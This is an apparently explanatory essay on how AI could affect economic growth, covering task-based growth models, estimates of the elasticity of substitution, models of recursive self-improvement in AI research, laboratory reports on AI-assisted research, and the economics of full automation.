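Software now does work that accounts for about 2% of American output. Workers earn about two-thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Cost share | Gain at σ = 0.2 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
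|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 in their draft of March 2026. A 19% gain in output spread over 20 years would add less than one percentage point to yearly growth. That summer, Jones also published a calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, now counted as half of all inputs. Output again rises by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. This result matches σ = 0.2, so Jones seems to have assumed that AI could do more of the work but that its output would be a poorer substitute for the rest.

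At σ = 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output, which over 20 years would add about 6% a year.

### When workers change jobs

The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves out anything that accountants and programmers produce after AI takes over their work. Whether they move to other jobs, as workers do on Clancy's assembly line, can matter more than the value of σ.

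Take an economy in which people do every task and all tasks are equally important. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks and can do them without limit. With σ at 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers and produces ten times as much, so output rises about 27-fold. The general formula becomes:

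Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

If the change took 30 years, output would grow by about 3.3% a year with the workers idle and 11.6% if they moved. If the larger gain came in 12 or 13 years, output would grow by about 30% a year, even if machines never did the last tenth of the work.

The 27-fold gain is an upper limit, because it assumes that an accountant is as good at nursing as a nurse and leaves out buildings and equipment. A hospital with twice as many nurses but no extra beds can't treat twice as many patients. If AI takes over half of all paid work, the displaced workers double the labour available for the other half, and the amount of capital stays the same, then with σ at 0.3 output rises by 48% instead of 19%. If investors also doubled the buildings and equipment, output would rise by about 138%. In this example, moving workers and adding capital raises output far more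 than increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would.

Many displaced workers would need years of training before taking new jobs, and some would retire instead. But a forecast that AI will add only 19% to output assumes that none of them ever does useful work again. Jones and Tonetti present that figure as an illustration, and their full model lets workers move to other work.

### How much past growth came from automation

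The full model relies on an estimate of how automation has raised total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain. In the model, a firm gives a task to machines as soon as they are cheaper than people. On the day of the switch the costs are about equal, so productivity doesn't change. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do:

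TFP growth = baseline + capital's cost share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's cost share, but nobody records which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool based on a language model, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. According to its answers, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

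Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They conclude that the baseline contributed almost nothing to TFP growth, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would have been lost, because the tasks they already did would have become so cheap that further progress on them would hardly have mattered.

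These figures depend heavily on the language model's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The model could easily have overestimated the rate, because Jones and Tonetti told it to list only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist. That leaves out work that appeared later, much of which people still do. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate the error. Most growth plausibly came from giving machines more kinds of work, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

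### Two simulations and three long-run outcomes

In the simulations, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. The slower simulation assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. The faster one raises the gap to 9.5 points, as in computer manufacturing from 1987 to 2017.

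The newest results are in Jones's (2026) slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He doesn't date the points on his charts, so the table uses the years that fit his growth rates and the text of the March draft.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in computer manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 2.6% around 2075 | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with a constant 2% trend | 1.15 times around 2060 | 3.2 times in 2040, 23.5 times around 2050 |

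The faster simulation, in which the whole economy behaves like computer manufacturing from 2020, would have put American incomes about a fifth above their earlier trend by now. Nothing like that has happened, so if the shift does occur, it will start later than the simulation assumes.

What happens in the long run depends on whether machines can eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti simulate three cases:

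- People always have to do about 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, and almost all income goes to workers.
- Machines take over every task by some date. Growth then explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Capital's share of income stays at about 38% and growth keeps rising. This is their baseline.

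In the slower simulation, nobody could tell these futures apart from growth data for the next 75 years.

For the baseline, they calculate a number that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is people's yearly improvement (0.5%), x is the share of human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output (3%). If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. Φ is about 1 in the slower simulation and about 2 in the faster one. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be about 1.3 in the slower simulation, so growth would eventually explode there too, but this would take more than 150 years according to a rough formula in the March draft.

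### How well do economists know σ?

No study measures σ for tasks directly, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and the more recent papers that Jones and Tonetti cite give 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by giving new tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are. A later version of their paper seems to use 0.2, the value Peter McCluskey cites on his blog, Bayesian Investor.

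These studies mostly cover moderate changes in wages and machine prices, so they provide little evidence of how firms would reorganise if a third of their inputs became almost free. Computing is the closest thing to a test, because its price has fallen so much.

The falling income share of computers suggests that σ is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3. Suppose the price of computing fell tenfold relative to other inputs after 2000. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.9%. It fell only to 3.0%, which would imply a σ of about 0.84. Jones and Tonetti can reply that computers took over new tasks, which kept their share up. The data fit both explanations. If σ is 0.84, unlimited cognitive work would raise output more than eightfold.

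### Could AI remove the weak links faster?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation too generally. In their model, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold them back. If nursing ever took 60% of all spending, a machine that did a tenth of nurses' work would be worth up to 6% of the economy, and thousands of engineers would be working on it.

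However, as Clancy argued against Besiroglu, companies have had this incentive for a century. The measured automation rate of 1.7% a year already includes their efforts, so stronger incentives alone are unlikely to raise that rate much. Coey's objection becomes more serious if AI also makes the research cheaper. Whether it does depends on weak links inside the laboratories.

Coey also proposes treating digital workers as a separate input, so that the amount of each task that gets done is:

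task output = machines' work + people's work + digital workers' work

Companies could add digital workers as fast as they could pay for them, whereas the human workforce grows by about 1% a year. This changes the mathematics less than it seems to, because a digital worker is a kind of machine, and the economic model already lets machines take over any task they can do cheaply. The important difference is speed, since one AI model might learn hundreds of occupations within a few years, while past automation shifted 1.7% of the remaining tasks to machines each year.

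Digital workers can do only digital work. At σ = 0.3, using them to automate half of all paid work raises output by 19% if displaced workers stay idle and by 138% if workers and capital both adjust fully. Cognitive work may also contain weak links. Jones notes in his essay that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

Coey's suggestion that machines might help people with the weak links seems harder to answer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines do a task, and machines never make people better at the tasks they still do. The model can represent an AI system that writes up a nurse's notes, freeing time for patients, as automating a separate task. But it leaves out a system that helps the nurse notice an infection earlier, which improves the human task itself. If many tools do this, people's productivity in weak links could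 grow much faster than the assumed 0.5% a year.

McCluskey accepts most of the model but rejects past data as a guide to AI. The data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that growth requires.

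He argues that software is no longer the main obstacle to useful robots and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. His evidence is mostly recent work on robot dexterity and benchmarks such as METR's time horizon, which he believes will generalise to physical work. But METR's tasks involve software, and even for software the results overstate what companies can delegate today. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a government competition in 2005. Of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960, all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong, according to a review cited in The Gradient.

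That record is a reason to doubt the 2030 date, though the earlier forecasters did not have robots that could learn from large amounts of data. If McCluskey is right about robots, he is probably also right that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce growth close to his own forecast. He goes too far when he says σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, because it matters just as much when electricity or copper is the scarce input.

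### If computers can replace any worker

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a very different conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, describes his model and then challenges one of its assumptions. People or computers can do any task:

X = L + Q/α

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace one unit of human work in every task without which output cannot keep growing. If compute keeps growing, computers must eventually do almost all of this essential work.

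If compute can replace any worker, no worker can earn more than the replacement would cost. Wages don't have to fall below today's level, but workers' share of income approaches zero. In a simple version with one kind of work, if computers do 99 times as much as all people together, people do 1% of the work and receive 1% of the income. Output grows with the supply of compute and no longer depends on people. This resembles Jones and Tonetti's case of full automation, which they treat as one of three possibilities.

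Bara replies that physical work may need far more compute than office work, or may be impossible to automate. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks like walking and grasping are much harder for computers than for people, while mathematics is much easier. In his example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21. If compute grows by 22% a year, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero.

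These dates are not useful as forecasts. Bara's example assumes 10^22 operations a year and only about 500,000 workers, but he says elsewhere that the world's AI chips could perform about 10^22 operations per second in 2025. With that figure and 3.5 billion workers, the world would already have hundreds of times the compute needed to do all their work if it were all cognitive. If the stock of compute kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been, then in about 12 years there would be enough to do all their work if it were all physical.

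Office workers still have jobs, so either Bara's estimate of the cost of replacing an hour of cognitive work is far too low or compute is not the main obstacle to automating their work. For many tasks, nobody yet knows how to make an AI system do them reliably, however much compute is available. Restrepo's conclusion therefore depends on better methods, training data and robots at least as much as on the supply of chips.

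Bara also argues that workers keep part of total income if machines can never do some essential physical task. Their share and the economy's growth rate again depend on σ. Bara sets σ to 1 and gives physical work a weight of one half, so workers receive half of all income forever, and output grows by about 10% a year if compute grows by 22% a year. If σ were 0.3, the same permanent need for human work would eventually limit growth to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers become more productive, and almost all income would go to workers.

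### Work that people want humans to do

Some work could stay human even if machines did it better, because customers want a person. Computers have been better at chess than any human for decades, but people still mostly watch humans play. The Gradient notes that chess has become more popular. Jones expects art, music and sport to keep some of their value for the same reason. Teaching and medicine combine work that people want a human to do with work where only the result matters. An AI system may explain fractions better than most teachers, but a child may try harder for a human teacher who would be disappointed by a lack of effort.

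A better robot would end a shortage of electricians, but not a preference for human musicians. Such preferences still depend on price. Most parents might choose a human tutor over an AI tutor at the same price, but many would choose the AI if the human cost 50 times as much. As wages rise, human work becomes more expensive relative to machine work, so stated preferences today are weak evidence of what people will pay for later.

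Rules and bargaining power also keep people in some jobs that machines could at least partly do. The Gradient cites the journalist Callum Williams's example of London Underground drivers, who earn nearly twice the national median even though technology that could replace at least part of their work has existed for decades. If voters and unions allow it, a government can change such rules much faster than engineers can build a reliable robot.

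A preference for human services limits growth differently from a shortage of skilled workers. Without enough electricians, companies can't build the data centres and factories that machines need, so the whole economy slows down. A shortage of human musicians doesn't limit how fast machines can produce goods or do research. But measured growth would still slow as human services took up more of people's spending. If human services made up 80% of spending and improved by 0.5% a year, while everything else grew by 30%, the economy as a whole would grow by 6.4%.

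## Human judgement and experiments as limits on AI research

A slowdown in computing power would matter much less if AI could compensate with better algorithms. If growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency, which has been growing threefold a year, would have to grow about 6.4-fold to keep effective compute growing as fast as before. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress would have to be about 1.7 times as fast, even though the supply of chips for experiments would be growing more slowly.

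Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes this will not happen. Others think it could happen soon, because AI systems already write much of the code for AI research. It may not happen if people still have to judge which ideas are worth trying, or if testing those ideas requires more chips than are available.

### When AI progress would speed itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

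Their model has two feedback loops. One runs directly from existing algorithms to new improvements, since past discoveries can help researchers make new ones but also use up the easy ones. The other loop runs through AI itself: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help with the research. Progress speeds itself up if the loops' combined strength is above one:

a + b · c > 1

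When existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, the yearly improvement in algorithms is a% larger, leaving aside any help from AI. Models also become c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability makes the yearly improvement b% larger.

For example, if a is 0.4 and b · c is 0.5, the total is 0.9. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement grows 1.87-fold (2^0.9), so the growth rate falls by about 7%. If the total were 1.1, the growth rate would rise by about 7% with each doubling. Economists have found that a is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so self-sustaining acceleration would probably have to come from AI's contribution.

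That contribution can shrink as research advances. If AI agents can write and run experiments but are poor judges of which ones to run, adding more agents helps less and less. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by the economist Benjamin Jones, say that extra compute for AI researchers becomes less useful if the number of human researchers doesn't keep up. A laboratory can also run short of chips for experiments or of the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. A shortage of good training data would also weaken the loop, because better algorithms would then add less to what models can do.

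AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If two steps in training each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that may not last.

METR saw something like this when it had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of how soon better models would stop making progress.

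### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues test their condition against data by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and the staff and compute for research have all tripled every year, so each doubling of research effort has gone with one doubling of efficiency.

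Progress speeds itself up only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. A doubling adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

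The threshold itself is uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples every year comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, and other estimates differ widely. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain required per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (an estimate for small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the same study's estimate for the largest models) | 18% |
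| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 15% |
| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate that includes all stages of training) | 7% |

The 9% estimate would be enough at tenfold growth, but it is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making researchers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold. If researchers account for a third of the cost of research and chips for the rest, research effort rises only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. On these figures, AI's help over the period as a whole was too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

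The effect may be stronger now. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would be about 19% per point, before correcting for the cost of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold.

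### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

The calibration does not show whether AI would keep helping if chips became scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by studying the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected estimates of staff, wages, chip prices and compute from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

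If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should buy much more compute per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how strongly they respond:

ln(research compute per researcher) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu found σ to be about 2.6. With σ above one, a growing number of AI researchers could keep raising research output even if the number of chips stayed the same, by designing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. Whether this led to an explosion would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

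They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A laboratory that wants to improve its largest models may need to test ideas on models nearly as large, which take more compute every year. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of large experiments, and adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

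The estimate of σ depends on whether the input is measured in compute or in full-size experiments. Suppose chips become four times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company starts using 36 times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in compute, the company has shifted heavily towards the input that became cheaper, so σ is about 2.6. But suppose its largest model also takes 36 times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs nine times as much relative to a researcher's pay, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before. Measured in full-size experiments, it has not shifted away from the input that became more expensive, so σ is zero.

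The data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio also conflicts with a later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

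The estimate of 2.6 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. By their own condition, a value below one means that chips would eventually limit research, although they describe these results as qualitatively similar.

That limit might still be very distant. If chips account for two thirds of research costs, the previous section's formula for unlimited software also gives the gain from unlimited AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips. The gain is almost 30-fold if σ is 0.89 and 1.5-fold if it is 0.5, and there is no gain if it is zero. Research could therefore accelerate dramatically before reaching the limit if σ is slightly below one, but not if it is near zero.

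Researchers can often predict how a method will work at full size from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of the size are reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at making such predictions. Small tests can also miss methods that help mainly at large scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues studied.

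### More capable AI researchers and cheaper ones

Most earlier models of automated research assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model, from October 2026, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute.

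If some tasks remain that only people can do, they limit research however cheap AI labour becomes:

maximum research = L · (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

L is what the human researchers could produce on their own, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. The formula is the same as the one for the case where all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli uses a baseline σ of 0.61, taken from the GATE model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

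| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 720 times | about 130,000 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore raises the ceiling at least tenfold. But a laboratory gets close to the ceiling only if it has enough AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, total research also can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, so a laboratory whose AI systems supply nine times as much labour as its human staff can produce at most ten times as much research as its staff could alone.

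The next table shows what the model gives for total research, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone, with σ at 0.61:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 9 times the staff | AI labour equal to 99 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, eleven times as much AI labour raises output by only about 30%, because the work is held up by the half that people must still do. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing to output if AI labour is nine times the human staff, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. A lasting acceleration therefore needs growth in both the share of tasks automated and the amount of AI labour. With a fixed number of chips, more AI labour can come only from greater efficiency.

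Tadepalli then compares the speed of each kind of progress with growth in research staff. Efficiency has to double at least once for every doubling of cumulative research, and his central estimate of 1.07 doublings barely meets this condition. The ceiling set by human tasks also has to double at least once, and he estimates 3.45 doublings. When he varies all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of cases.

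The main uncertainty is how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The estimate for capability is less reliable than it looks. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. The result, about 60% of the remaining work, is based on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. A task's length is also a poor measure of how much judgement it requires. Deciding which of two experiments to run may take an experienced researcher ten minutes, so under this assumption AI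 can already do it.

He acknowledges that he also leaves out the chips that experiments need. If research requires a fixed number of large experiments per researcher, making AI labour cheaper or more capable would not be enough. But AI might need fewer experiments if it chose them much better than any person could, and his model counts such an improvement only as extra efficiency.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that AI's help has so far been too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI has recently added to research, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have. Even if both of his conditions hold, the acceleration could be years away.

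### What the laboratories report

Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each its Claude models did. The share of work that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched staff members' ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time.

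By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Jungco (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This ratio measures how much the agents work, not how much useful research they produce. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

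These figures mostly describe work that people have already defined. Epoch AI mapped 62 tasks in AI research and engineering and judged that AI already led the work of writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code. It judged that AI only helped people think when they were choosing what to work on, allocating compute or deciding what to release. Epoch AI calls these ratings best guesses.

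The remaining human work can hold back the rest. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but human review of that code then became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that goes to work AI doesn't speed up, and s is the speed-up on everything else. If h is 30% and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that eight times as much code at Anthropic need not mean eight times as much research if other work is the bottleneck. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

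Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of automating research. It concluded that the staff survey behind that case provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

If researchers were several times as productive, models should be improving faster, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that they are. The scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the capabilities index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen about 29 points a year since. The 95% interval for the speed-up is a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other companies' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4.

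This is much stronger evidence than a survey, even though Anthropic redacted a lot of it and the faster period has lasted only about a year. But it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout, and METR found that AI mainly helped people with their research and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

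The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. All six of its forecasters now expect an AI system to match the best human researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. If the faster pace holds steady, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, in their model it would bring four to five years' worth.

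Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, writing for the publication Scheme, reply that a one-time jump fits the data equally well. If it came from a single larger training run, they think the true speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Another year of data should help separate these explanations, if Anthropic lets outsiders see it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

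Laboratories might also hold back deliberately. OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement, according to Fortune (2026).

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study. Beyond that, much depends on how AI researchers would cope with fewer new chips. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and keeps helping as much after the drop in compute growth from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold, progress would still be about 1.4 times as fast as before AI began to help. If every researcher needs a fixed number of large experiments, most of that gain would disappear. According to The Decoder, compute would limit the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, where no people are needed.

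## How fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work

Forecasters disagree about whether machines will become able to do every job in production more cheaply than people. In most growth models, the economy would grow much faster if they did, because companies could expand their workforce by building machines instead of waiting for the population to grow.

Today, an economy that adds factories without adding workers gets less and less out of each one. Economists often write output as:

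Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

Doubling capital (buildings and equipment) alone raises output by only 23%, while doubling capital and labour together doubles output. But the human workforce grows by about 1% a year, however much people invest.

Under full automation, investment can expand labour as well as capital. Output then rises in proportion to the total stock of machines, and its growth rate depends on how much of it people reinvest:

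g = s/v − δ

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest, v is the value of the capital stock in years of output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, an economy that reinvests 20% of its output grows 3% a year, about today's rate. If it reinvests everything, it grows 35% a year and doubles its output about every two years.

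Full automation would therefore lead to explosive growth only if people also reinvested much more than they do now, or if the machines produced much more for their cost.

### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could be cheap enough for the economy to grow by 30% a year if people reinvested 20% of output. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. At recent chip prices, an AI system that did as much computation and worked as well as a person would cost about $15,000. All the economy's capital, including the AI workers, would then be worth only about eight months of output instead of 2.5 years.

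Their formula also gives the share of output people would have to reinvest at other prices:

| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output reinvested for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

Nobody knows the true cost. A higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10^16 operations a second, gives the last row, where explosive growth would leave nothing to consume. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to keep falling, halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

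The calculation leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial systems that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to reinvest 83% of output, though many jobs need no robot and one robot can work several shifts. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 30% of the machines wore out every year, the share of output they had to reinvest at $15,000 per worker would double to 40%, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

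### From fast growth to accelerating growth

With technology fixed, as assumed so far, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if machines also do research, because everyone can use an idea at once. Clancy and Besiroglu point out that Maxwell's equations, unlike a building, don't get more crowded as more people use them. Doubling the number of machines therefore doubles output with existing methods, and the extra AI researchers also find better ones.

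Erdil and Besiroglu express this with two equations:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

K now includes AI workers, and I is investment in research. β measures how strongly output responds to more machines, λ how much extra research effort helps, and φ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if:

λ/φ + β > 1

For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually improves technology by 25%. If β is 1, doubling everything then raises output 2.5-fold, and each doubling of the machine stock takes about 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes 1.6 and the one after that 1.3, and the model reaches infinite output after about ten years. Infinite output is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth first.

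Many economists think growth accelerated before about 1900 because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could restart the process, because an economy could use its output to make more AI researchers. He tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

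In their review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough on its own.

### Land, energy and the speed of investment

Growth could also be limited by things that machines can't make more of, such as land and sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for about a 67-fold expansion. At 30% a year, output would grow 67-fold in 16 years. Explosive growth could therefore last more than a decade before land or energy limited the size of the economy, though waste heat might become a problem sooner.

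Erdil and Besiroglu also consider limits that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since people began farming, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the growth of the human population. Based on that record, a statistical rule for rare events gives a 40% chance that a second will appear before growth speeds up by another factor of ten. They think the real chance is much lower, partly because none of the candidates they examined looks strong enough. Their lower estimate is a judgement, because one past bottleneck is very little evidence and the next may be hard to recognise in advance.

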